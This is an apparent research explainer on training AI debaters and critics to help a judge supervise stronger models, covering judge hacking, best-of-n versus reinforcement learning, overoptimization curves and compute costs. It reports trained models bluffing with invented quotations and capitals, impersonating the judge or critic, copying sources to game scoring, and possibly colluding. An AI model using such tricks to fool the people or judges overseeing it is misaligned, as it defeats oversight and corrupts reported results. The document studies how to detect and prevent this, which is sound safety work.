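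Instructions to be honest didn't restrain the critic. Training led to the same behaviour whether the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic often conceded at first but rarely did later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, which was often useful, and to complain about ambiguities in the problem, which seldom won a majority of the votes.

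Training both roles together also seems to matter. Freezing the critic brought no benefit in preliminary runs, which is hard to reconcile with the null result from optimizing the critic with best-of-n. Allowing draws didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues don't explain why, but a critic that can accept a draw may have less incentive to look for errors.

### Adding a rebuttal when the judge is weaker

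To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate.

With this weaker judge, adding a critique improved both the judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly reached the level achieved with the standard judge and a single critique. The weaker judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at about the same rate, which suggests that a proposer can learn from a fairly inaccurate judge as long as the judge doesn't get worse too quickly.

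The debates themselves were less encouraging. When the debate consisted of a single critique, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could give a rebuttal, it used capitals and accusations too, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

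The rebuttal brought no benefit with the standard judge in preliminary runs. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals didn't help their judges, but left open whether rebuttals might be useful in training. It therefore makes sense to try one critique first and add a rebuttal if the judge's reliability still falls quickly.

### Changing the judge's task instead

Kenton and colleagues also tried two methods that needed no critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize an incorrect one. But the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This result came from a preliminary run that didn't use separate validation problems.

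In the second method, the proposer divided its solution into short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster, so the format didn't make the judge harder to fool. The team speculates that following the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

### Players with instructions to mislead

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give a wrong but convincing answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, writing in one solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, it learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a normally prompted proposer. With the standard judge, accuracy and the judge's MCC again held up better with a critic than without one.

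With the weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level, but the judge became less reliable. Throughout training, it continued to believe the arithmetic errors that the critic made up.

This is a mild test, as the team acknowledges. Training can easily override a prompt when disobeying it earns more reward. A model that had learned to deceive might find ways to keep deceiving without losing reward. Two copies of such a model could also collude to fool the judge, and debate only works if both sides try to win. Kenton and colleagues expect to avoid this by starting with models that don't yet collude, but their experiments don't test whether training keeps them from colluding.

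### A critic rewarded for the truth

Kenton and colleagues also tested giving the critic an incentive to be truthful. They froze the proposer and used the correct answers to train the critic in two different ways.

The team first rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, which it learned to do reasonably well. Then they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. This also worked, but slowly. So the critic could recognize many errors but had trouble getting the judge to recognize them. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

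The judge's task may also have been harder than it looked, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, for instance if two sign errors cancel out, so after confirming an error the judge might still have needed to solve the problem. Asking the judge whether the reasoning is sound would make better use of a critic, but the judge's verdicts would be harder to score with an answer key.

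The slow progress suggests that penalizing unfounded critiques may not be enough to fix debate. Even a critic with a perfect incentive to be truthful still has to persuade the judge, so the judge may also need to improve.

### Recognizing judge hacking during training

Several changes in the transcripts should prompt a closer look:

- One role's reward approaches its maximum, although the problems haven't changed.
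- A player writes as if it were the judge, announces the verdict or talks about its reward.
- Players rely more on confident language, capitals and bold text, or call the problem itself faulty.
- The judge's explanations get shorter and repeat one player's argument. In training without a critic, they shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

None of these signs proves that the proposer is exploiting the judge. A rising reward can mean that the proposer is getting better, and the weaker judge's responses became shorter even in the set-up that worked best. If the developer can obtain a small sample with known answers, measuring the judge's MCC on it is more informative. Where no answers exist, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger held-out judge. It could miss the same tricks, but it would at least provide a second check.

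It also matters how many answers a judge leaves unscored. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using simple measures of word overlap that approximated what AI judges look for. The models learned to copy the documents instead of answering. Their accuracy on a set of biomedical questions averaged 0.21, down from 0.51 before training, but a judge that only checked faithfulness to the documents would have rated the copied text highly. One such judge gave no score to 28% to 41% of answers from the models that copied most, so its average for those models left these answers out.

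Nagori also found that a penalty for bad formatting, a common measure against gaming, increased copying. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone. Word limits for critics could also have side effects, so developers should read transcripts again after adding one.

Software bugs can also produce results that look like judge hacking. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines an experiment on QuALITY in which RLHF had seemed to teach models to mislead people. The effect disappeared with a newer model and some minor fixes. After two further bug fixes, training appeared to greatly improve the models' true performance. In the programming part of the original experiment, the software had truncated about 35% of the prompts. Before concluding that a model has exploited the judge, a developer should check that the players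 and the judge received complete texts.

### Beyond competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues could measure accuracy reliably because they used mathematics problems, but the judge also had something definite to check. It could confirm that a particular value was impossible even though it couldn't find the right answer. A judge may have nothing comparable to check when assessing a claim that a research plan is promising or a summary is misleading, and would then find it harder to dismiss a confident but empty critique. The researchers consider such tasks the most important next step.

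The judge and the players were also closely related models. This may be realistic if developers use each generation of models to supervise the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect. This setup is less informative about people supervising a system that reasons in unfamiliar ways.

The critic's bluffing matters less if developers deploy only the proposer's first answer, as Kenton and colleagues intend. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But the critics shout and invent quotations, which the team describes as a sign of judge hacking. This behaviour gives little reason to expect that the judge will keep recognizing bluffs.

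### Making the critic name a testable flaw

An external check can make bluffing pointless. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific flaw in the generator's output, such as a false date in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. A tool then tests whether the flaw is real, so the critic doesn't have to persuade a judge. If the flaw is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

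The method relies on the fact that an output is fully correct only if it passes every relevant check. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output a passes check c for task s, and 0 if it fails. Passing every check means that the lowest value of R over all checks is 1. Testing them all may be impossible, so the critic searches for the check most likely to fail, and training aims for

max over generators, min over critics: E[R(s, a, c)].

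Wu and colleagues first tested this on short biographies, using a tool that compares claims with Wikipedia. In Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed about 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for theirs. The same tool also measured the final result, so any mistakes it makes could have affected both training and evaluation.

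The gains on programming were smaller. The average score across several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training on ordinary test cases gave scores of 52.3 and 55.9, although it used about eleven times as many problems.

Freezing the critic again caused problems. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator learned to avoid them, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. When a smaller model wrote biographies, a slightly higher share of its facts were correct with the frozen critic (82.5%) than with the one that kept training (81.7%). But this was partly because the model wrote less with the frozen critic, giving 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

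The method depends heavily on the tool. When Wu and colleagues replaced the tool's results with random ones, the smaller model scored 60.7% after training, down from 61.9% before. The method also can't test for many important flaws, because no database or program can establish that an argument is misleading.

The two approaches could still be combined. A critic could submit a calculation or counterexample to a tool, and the judge could see whether the tool had confirmed it, much as judges on QuALITY see which quotations are verified. In the network problem from the best-of-n experiments, the tool could have corrected the critic's miscalculated counterexample before the judge relied on it. The judge would still have to decide how much a confirmed flaw matters, and a critic could exploit that decision too, but it would find it harder to invent a flaw.

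## What each procedure optimizes, and whether best-of-n predicts training

Best-of-n selection, critique-and-refinement, DPO and reinforcement learning all push a debater towards arguments that the judge prefers. They differ in which arguments they can produce, and in whether success on one question changes what the debater writes on later ones.

| Procedure | What it maximizes | Where it searches | What it changes |
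|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The judge's predicted score for one argument | n drafts from the existing model | This argument only |
| Critique-and-refinement | The predicted helpfulness of a critique, sometimes also the score of the revision | Rewrites of one draft | This argument only |
| DPO | Agreement with the judge's preferences between stored pairs of speeches | The model's weights | Behaviour on all questions |
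| Reinforcement learning | The average reward over newly generated debates | The model's weights | Behaviour on all questions |

Best-of-n maximizes the score r(x, y) over n drafts y for a single prompt x. Reinforcement learning looks for weights θ that maximize

E_x E_{y∼π_θ}[ r(x, y) ],

the average reward over all prompts and everything the model writes in response. Critique-and-refinement is harder to describe this way. The critique becomes part of the prompt, so a rewrite can contain a point that the model would hardly ever have put in a first draft, although it usually stays close to the draft it started from.

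### Distance from the original model

The usual measure of how far optimization has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original model π_ref and an optimized one π, it is

D_KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The divergence is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A divergence of zero means the two models behave identically. At 1 nat, a typical output of the optimized model is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the original.

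Best-of-n leaves the weights alone but still changes the distribution of arguments that reach the judge. Let u be a draft's percentile by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection makes that draft more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹, so the best drafts become n times as likely and the worst almost disappear. For the selected drafts, log u averages −1/n, so the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) is

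log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats per argument for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 2.50 for n = 32. With n = 16, a debater that selects in each of three rounds can move up to 5.5 nats over the whole debate.

The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long treated it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. With n = 4, best-of-n selection gives the bad answer one time in 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n increases, the formula's value keeps growing, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

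The bound is nearly exact when the model almost never writes the same draft twice, which is normal for 100-word arguments. It can be far too high at a very low temperature, when the drafts are almost identical.

### Best-of-n and the optimum of reinforcement learning

As in the derivation of DPO, reinforcement learning with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence has an optimum that multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales. The result depends on the size of the rewards, while best-of-n uses only their order. The table shows the difference for three drafts that were equally likely at first.

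| Scores of the three drafts | Probabilities with best-of-2 | Probabilities at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 11.1%, 33.3%, 55.6% | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.71 | 11.1%, 33.3%, 55.6% | 6.0%, 44.6%, 49.3% |

When the top two drafts are almost tied, reinforcement learning treats them almost alike. Best-of-2 favours the winner just as strongly as before.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are exactly equivalent if the reward r is log u, where u is a draft's percentile, and β is 1/(n − 1), because e^(r/β) is then uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore solves a reinforcement-learning problem whose reward ignores how much better one draft is than another.

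In small worked examples, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n came very close to the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence, but the probabilities it assigned to particular outputs could differ greatly from those at the optimum. Two debaters can be equally persuasive and equally far from the original model and still argue differently, which is important for anyone using best-of-n to predict whether training will produce honest arguments or tricks.

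*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares reinforcement learning within a limit of Δ nats to best-of-n with n = e^Δ. On that scale, 20 drafts per argument correspond to a limit of about 3 nats, and a limit of 10 nats corresponds to about 22,000 drafts.

### Overoptimization curves

A model that optimizes an imperfect score usually improves by the true standard at first, then gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized GPT-3 series models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

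With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the initial benefit of optimization, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 (d² = 4 nats), which takes about 150 drafts to reach. Best-of-16 would reach about 90% of the peak score, and an experimenter who stopped there would see only improvement. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends more slowly at large distances.

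Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or damage. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare methods. The difference also makes it doubtful that converting nats of KL into a number of drafts is a good guide to real training. A model can change in ways that don't affect the reward but still increase the divergence.

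The methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Even then, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although the team warned that this might depend on their training settings.

They also compared two model sizes. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring for debate, where debaters are supposed to become stronger than their judge, but two sizes of an old model are not much evidence.

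*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) is the clearest later test of the formulas. It applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula is itself quadratic in d. The test therefore supports a rise and fall in true performance, but doesn't show that trained models need a different formula from best-of-n.

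*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the decline by a threshold beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to prevent the decline in best-of-n without changing the reward model.

None of these curves comes from debate. Gao and colleagues studied one player with a fixed scorer, while in debate the opponent also affects the score. A better opponent can expose the errors that a proposer has learned to exploit, or introduce errors of its own.

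### The dispute over best-of-n as a stand-in

Some of Khan's co-authors have defended best-of-n as a substitute for training debaters. One called it a "really good approximation" of reinforcement learning. Another called it reasonable for moderate amounts of training, but added that real training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider spread of Elo ratings. They were replying to a reader who had expected the debaters to learn from the judge's gradient, which shows how small changes to an argument would affect the verdict. The reader thought that results without training would generalize much less, but admitted that nobody can calculate a human judge's gradient.

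Arcadia Alignment made a stronger claim for its nested version of best-of-n, in which both sides select their arguments. It considers success under best-of-n necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with the same debate format.

Best-of-n uses about as many samples as a single training step, far fewer than a full training run. Arcadia Alignment argues that it still shows the effect of optimization directly, whereas a training step dilutes the effect through a small change in the weights. The proposer's win rate moved by more than 20 percentage points, and judge hacking sometimes appeared at n = 10, which is at most 1.40 nats per solution. Based on the results of Gao and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment expects the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training, but not the final accuracy, because reinforcement learning goes further along the curve. It adds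 that this correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

A good objection to substituting best-of-n for training is that training can make a very rare behaviour common. If one solution in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.5, best-of-16 selects the trick 1.6% of the time. At the optimum of reinforcement learning with β = 0.05, the model uses it 96% of the time. Best-of-n would need about 3,100 drafts per solution to match that.

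Training can find a rare trick without thousands of drafts of any one solution. In the 2026 experiment in which the critic learned to condemn everything, each step used 512 debates. A trick that appears in one debate in 1,000 would turn up about once every two steps, and each success would make it more likely on other problems. A long run can also reach behaviour that the original model would practically never produce, by reinforcing a series of intermediate behaviours.

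This matters most for tricks that work on any question. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, nearly all solutions eventually contained text impersonating the critic or judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that best-of-n can't show a trick spreading from one question to another.

Calling success with best-of-n "necessary" for success in training is therefore too strong. A useful tactic can be as rare as a harmful one, so training may succeed where best-of-n finds nothing. Judge hacking at n = 10 is a serious warning because it shows that the judge's weaknesses are already easy to find, but its absence is much weaker evidence that training will be safe.

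The researchers behind that 2026 experiment distinguished three kinds of experiment that don't involve training:

- An experimenter can run debates with the original model and check how well the judge's verdicts, or the proposer's rewards, match the truth. This indicates the direction in which training will start.
- Repeated sampling can approximate a longer stretch of training, by best-of-n or by weighting each output by e^(r/β). It covers only behaviour that the original model produces reasonably often, and the estimates become noisy when high rewards are rare.
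- A more targeted search can put earlier debates and their rewards into the prompt, or optimize the prompt itself. This may find behaviour that sampling would miss, but the model isn't learning in the same way as in reinforcement learning.

The researchers expected all three kinds to agree about the start of training, and were unsure how well the last two would predict the rest. They had mostly used the first, which helped them improve their prompts. When they tried the third, debaters reasoned explicitly about how to persuade the judge, but the researchers doubted that reinforcement learning would lead to the same behaviour.

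A check at the start of training isn't enough, because in the paper's training run the judge's accuracy fell sharply only after 50 steps.

### A conflict over optimizing the critic

Optimizing the critic is a good test of whether best-of-n can substitute for reinforcement learning, because the two methods have produced different results. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable gain from optimizing the critic with best-of-n, while Kenton and colleagues concluded from preliminary runs with frozen critics that training both roles together was essential.

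The results also differ on whether an ordinary critic helps. Arcadia Alignment's unoptimized critic reduced judge hacking on two of its three tasks, but the frozen critics in the training runs did no better than having no critic. A full explanation has to cover both differences.

One possible reason is greater pressure on the proposer, which can learn over a long run to avoid a frozen critic's usual objections, as the generator in *RLAC* did to some extent. If so, a frozen critic should help early in training and help less later, but Kenton and colleagues reported only that the runs did no better overall.

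The critics also differed. Arcadia Alignment used the same model as proposer and critic, and forbade the critic to concede. Kenton and colleagues don't identify their frozen critics, which they accessed through an API. If those critics were weaker than the proposer or conceded too readily, a better frozen critic might have been enough. Arcadia Alignment also averaged the judge's scores over 50 critiques of each solution, while a proposer in training gets its reward after a single critique. Training averages out some of the noise from single critiques over many steps, so this difference probably matters less than it appears.

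Differences between the judges may explain why the ordinary critic helped in only one of the experiments. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could reason before voting, whereas Arcadia Alignment's had to answer in one token. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about programming problems, accuracy rose mainly in the condition without a critic, so a critic had less to add. A judge that already finds the common errors may benefit only from a critic that has learned to find other errors.

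The tasks also differed. A critic can sometimes refute a program with one counterexample, but finding an error in a competition mathematics solution may take more skill.

Both findings are also uncertain, so the conflict between them could be mostly noise. Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive, and Kenton and colleagues published no figures for their frozen critics.

A decisive experiment would train the same proposer on the same problems, with the same judge, word limit and learning rate, and change only the critic. It would need several random seeds and at least these versions:

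- no critic
- a frozen copy of the original model
- a frozen critic taken from the end of an earlier training run
- a critic that trains alongside the proposer with its own weights
- a critic that trains alongside the proposer and shares its weights.

If pressure is the explanation, the frozen original critic should at first do as well as a critic that keeps learning, then do worse later. If the critic's skill matters more than its ability to adapt, a frozen critic from the end of training should do as well as one that keeps learning. If there is an advantage only when the proposer and critic share weights, that would suggest that practising criticism improves the proposer directly. Repeating the experiment with a one-token judge would test the effect of the judge's reasoning.

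The experimenter should also run nested best-of-n before training and at several checkpoints. At present, the most likely outcome seems to be that optimizing the critic shows no benefit in the first run but does in later ones. Best-of-n would then describe the current model accurately but predict the results of training poorly.

### Worst-case loss and regret

A theoretical result suggests that the critic's objective can matter as much as its skill. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem over T rounds. In each round, a Proposer answers a new yes-or-no question, a Responder argues against the answer, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge, and they never see the correct answers.

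A debater's loss is the number of rounds it loses, and its worst-case loss is the most it could lose against any opponent and any sequence of questions. Minimizing worst-case loss is useless as a goal for the Responder, because the Proposer might give the correct answer with an irrefutable argument in every round. Even the best Responder would then lose all T rounds, so every strategy has the same worst-case loss, including one that always helps the Proposer.

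Regret leaves out the losses that a debater could not have avoided. The Responder's regret is its loss minus the number of rounds in which the Proposer was irrefutable. The Proposer's regret equals its loss, because a Proposer that knew the judge's rules would never have to lose.

Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers the Proposer gives is at most the sum of the two players' regrets. Suppose that 70 of 100 rounds are irrefutable and that the Proposer loses 10 of the others. The Responder loses 90 rounds, 70 of which it couldn't have won, so its regret is 20. Adding the Proposer's regret of 10 gives 30. The Proposer's answer is correct in every irrefutable round, so it can be wrong in at most the other 30.

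They also give an example in which the choice of objective decides whether the Proposer learns. The Proposer repeatedly faces the same question, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the correct answer. If the Proposer uses the other, the judge accepts whatever the Responder says. The Proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument, and tries another only after losing.

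A Responder that minimizes worst-case loss can agree every time. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time, it never loses and so never changes its answer. Over T rounds, the expected number of wrong answers is at least T/4, or 250 in 1,000 rounds. A Responder that minimizes regret can contradict every answer. The Proposer then keeps losing until it finds the correct answer and the decisive argument, and it gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

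The example shows the value of a critic that objects, but it is not evidence for training one, because the Responder that works here follows a fixed rule and does not learn.

The failure also depends on planning for the worst case, which reinforcement learning doesn't do. Training on average reward still favours an objection that sometimes works over agreement that never does. Kenton and colleagues compared several critiques of the same solution, which cancels out losses that no critique could have avoided. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that their kind of training will fail.

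Minimizing regret doesn't guarantee success either. In another example, debaters that minimize worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest exploring cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the correct answer, and debate is meant for models that developers can't trust to have that goal.

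These guarantees also assume that the judge never misapplies its own rules. For some tasks that cooperating debaters could learn from a perfect judge with at most d mistakes, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes when k is large. The judges in the 2026 training experiments made errors throughout, so even a low-regret critic would not have guaranteed an accurate proposer.

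## Compute costs and choosing a procedure

Best-of-n selection and critique-and-refinement add model calls to every debate. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute at the start, but the trained model then writes each argument in a single call. Which option takes less compute overall depends mostly on how often the model will be used afterwards.

### Counting the calls in one debate

In a three-round debate, each of the two debaters submits one argument per round. Without optimization, that takes 6 calls to the debater model. With best-of-16, the debaters write 6 × 16 = 96 arguments and the preference model scores all 96.

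Critique-and-refinement with eight critiques takes 10 calls per argument, or 60 per debate, and each debate also requires scoring 48 critiques. Combining best-of-4 with eight critiques takes 96 calls and 96 scorings per debate, the same as best-of-16.

These counts leave out the final verdict, which takes the same compute under every procedure, and the spare drafts that Khan and colleagues generated to meet their word limits. With three drafts for each candidate argument, best-of-16 takes 288 drafts per debate.

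Scoring a draft usually takes much less compute than writing one. The debater reads a story of about 7,000 tokens and writes up to 150 words, while the preference model reads a transcript of at most 900 words and outputs one letter. Best-of-n is also faster than its number of calls suggests, because the debater can write all the drafts in parallel. Each round then takes two sequential steps, writing and scoring, while the combined procedure takes six.

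On QuALITY, the easiest way to reduce compute may be to hold fewer rounds. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was no higher after three rounds than after one, and a one-round debate with best-of-16 needs only 32 arguments. But on tasks where the judge relies on rebuttals, cutting rounds could remove the most helpful part of the debate.

### When training becomes cheaper

Let a be the price of writing an argument, critique or rewrite, s the price of a scoring, and T the total cost of training. A best-of-16 debate costs 96a + 96s, and a debate between trained models costs 6a. Training becomes cheaper after

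D = T / (90a + 96s)

debates. The table uses **assumed prices** of $0.01 for a, $0.001 for s and $3,000 for T. Under these assumptions, a debate between trained models costs $0.06.

| Procedure | Arguments, critiques and rewrites | Scorings | Cost per debate | Debates before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 24 | 24 | $0.26 | 14,700 |
| Best-of-16 | 96 | 96 | $1.06 | 3,000 |
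| 8 critiques | 60 | 48 | $0.65 | 5,100 |
| 16 critiques | 108 | 96 | $1.18 | 2,700 |
| Best-of-4 with 8 critiques | 96 | 96 | $1.06 | 3,000 |

Training saves almost exactly $1 per debate compared with best-of-16, so at these prices the break-even number of debates is about equal to the training cost T in dollars. If calls and scorings cost a tenth as much, training would break even after about 30,000 debates. T should include failed runs and tuning, and a developer has to pay most of it again when switching to a new base model, while best-of-n works with the new model immediately.

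The calculation assumes that the trained debater is as persuasive as the one it replaces. Best-of-4 is also a more realistic alternative to training than best-of-16, since it was only slightly less persuasive in the tournament. Training takes almost five times as long to save as much compute as it used when the alternative is best-of-4 rather than best-of-16.

The case for training is stronger when users only need answers. Deploying only the proposer's first response, as Kenton and colleagues intend, takes one call. Searching at every use, for example by writing 16 solutions with one critique each and scoring the results, would cost about $0.34 per answer instead of $0.01 at the assumed prices. Training would then pay for itself after about 9,200 answers, which a widely used assistant would reach very quickly.

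### Searching both sides

Best-of-16 stays affordable because a stock sentence stands in for the opponent, so the calls for each turn simply add up. If the experimenter tests every option against the other side's actual replies, they multiply. With N solutions, M critiques of each solution and R rebuttals to each critique, the number of debater calls is

N + NM + NMR.

Arcadia Alignment's tree takes 50 + 2,500 + 50,000 = 52,550 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, which the team gives as 52,500. These calls cost about $500 in total, or about one cent each. At that rate, the 28 problems in the main experiment would have cost about $14,000.

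Judging with a small open-weight model cost about $3 per problem, for half an hour on an H200 GPU. Trying another judge of this kind on an existing tree therefore costs a few dollars per problem, but changing the proposer's prompt means generating the whole tree again.

Judging takes little compute only if the experimenter has access to the judge's probabilities. If a commercial model doesn't provide them, the experimenter has to estimate each score from repeated votes, across 50,000 debates.

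Longer debates quickly become too expensive. If the critic wrote 20 replies to every rebuttal, the tree would need about 1.05 million calls, or roughly $10,000 per problem. Searching all six arguments of the three-round debate with 16 options each would produce almost 17 million (16⁶) complete debates. Arcadia Alignment mentions a possible remedy, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only the more promising branches. But the branches worth exploring depend on how strongly each side optimizes, so each combination of n and m would need its own search.

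A much smaller tree is probably enough for a first test. A tree with 16 solutions, 8 critiques of each and no rebuttals takes 144 calls, or about $1.44 at one cent per call. The $500 that Arcadia Alignment spent on one problem would then cover almost 350 problems. Each solution's score would be noisier, but the larger number of problems should give a better idea of whether a critic helps on average. A tree this small can't show much about a heavily optimized critic, because there are only eight critiques of each solution to choose from.

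### What the training studies disclose

Generating the data for preference training took fairly little compute. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the two rounds of data collection required about 45,000 speeches and 20,000 verdicts. Fewer than 500 best-of-16 debates would require as many speeches.

Arnesen and colleagues used batches of 32 pairs, so one pass through the final dataset takes about 470 updates. To save memory, they trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They don't report the type of GPU, the training time or the total cost.

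The researchers whose critic learned to reject every solution estimated that each step of their reinforcement learning used about 5 million input tokens, 2 million output tokens and 4 million tokens in the weight update. At about $2.50 per step, a run of 100 steps cost about $250. The estimate appears to leave out the cost of the judge. Their original budget was about ten times too low because they had forgotten that each problem needs a group of debates. Running four set-ups three times each would cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

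A training run with about 51,000 debates cost $250, half as much as Arcadia Alignment's tree for a single problem. The training run used a small open-weight model with short outputs, while the tree used a much more expensive commercial model. Even so, best-of-n isn't always the cheaper test. It saves the most when the model of interest is expensive to train, or when only its owner can train it.

Kenton and colleagues disclose much less about absolute costs. They report neither hardware nor cost, use a proprietary algorithm, and give progress as a percentage of a run whose length they don't state. They say debate took more steps to reach its peak than training without a critic, and attribute this to the lower learning rate and the use of only half of each batch to train solutions.

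Suppose the model writes eight versions of whichever turn is being trained. Without a critic, a group of eight solutions takes 8 model calls and 64 judge votes. With one critique, training on solutions takes 16 calls and 64 votes, and training on critiques, which happens equally often, takes another 9 calls and 64 votes. By this rough count, debate needs about three times as many calls and twice as many votes for every eight solutions that contribute to an update. The smaller learning rate may also require more updates, which would add to the compute.

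Using separate weights for the two roles would double the memory needed. Kenton and colleagues also say that debate makes the software more complex and reinforcement learning harder in general, and a count of calls doesn't include either difficulty.

### Which procedure to use

| Purpose | Procedure | Check first | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a protocol | Best-of-n on both sides, with a small tree | The model solves the problems sometimes but not always | The proposer's win rate rises while its accuracy falls |
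| Labelling a small set of hard questions | Best-of-4 debates, with several verdicts per question | The judge does better with a debate than alone on questions with known answers | This advantage disappears on known questions mixed into the set |
| Producing a model to deploy | Reinforcement learning, with a critic that trains alongside the proposer | The critic is better than the judge at checking answers | The reward rises while the judge's MCC falls on a labelled sample |
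| Working without access to weights | Best-of-n, starting with n = 4 | Best-of-4 beats a single draft with a held-out judge | More drafts raise the win rate only with the judge that selects them |

The stopping sign is useful for testing a protocol because it can appear after spending a few dollars per problem. The experimenter can then change the critic's instructions or add a rebuttal before paying for training. If the model is small and open-weight, a short training run may cost no more than the tree, and it also shows whether tricks spread from one problem to another.

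Labelling rarely involves enough debates to justify training. For 500 questions, best-of-4 would cost about $130 at the assumed prices and best-of-16 about $530. People's time is a much larger expense. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 verdicts, or at least nine minutes each. Collecting several verdicts per question may still be worthwhile, because weighting up to six votes by the judges' confidence raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six verdicts on each of 500 questions would take more than 450 hours, so it makes sense to collect extra verdicts only where the first judge is unsure.

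It isn't clear whether the extra votes helped by cancelling out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. If the judges' mistakes are the main problem, several people can read the same debate. Otherwise, each verdict may need a new debate.

To train a model for deployment, developers who have an answer key for the training problems can simply use RLVR. Those without one can check the critic, which takes very little compute compared with training. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, so a failed check may mean that the judge is too weak. Preference training takes less compute than a long reinforcement-learning run, but the version tested on debaters taught them only to defend assigned answers.

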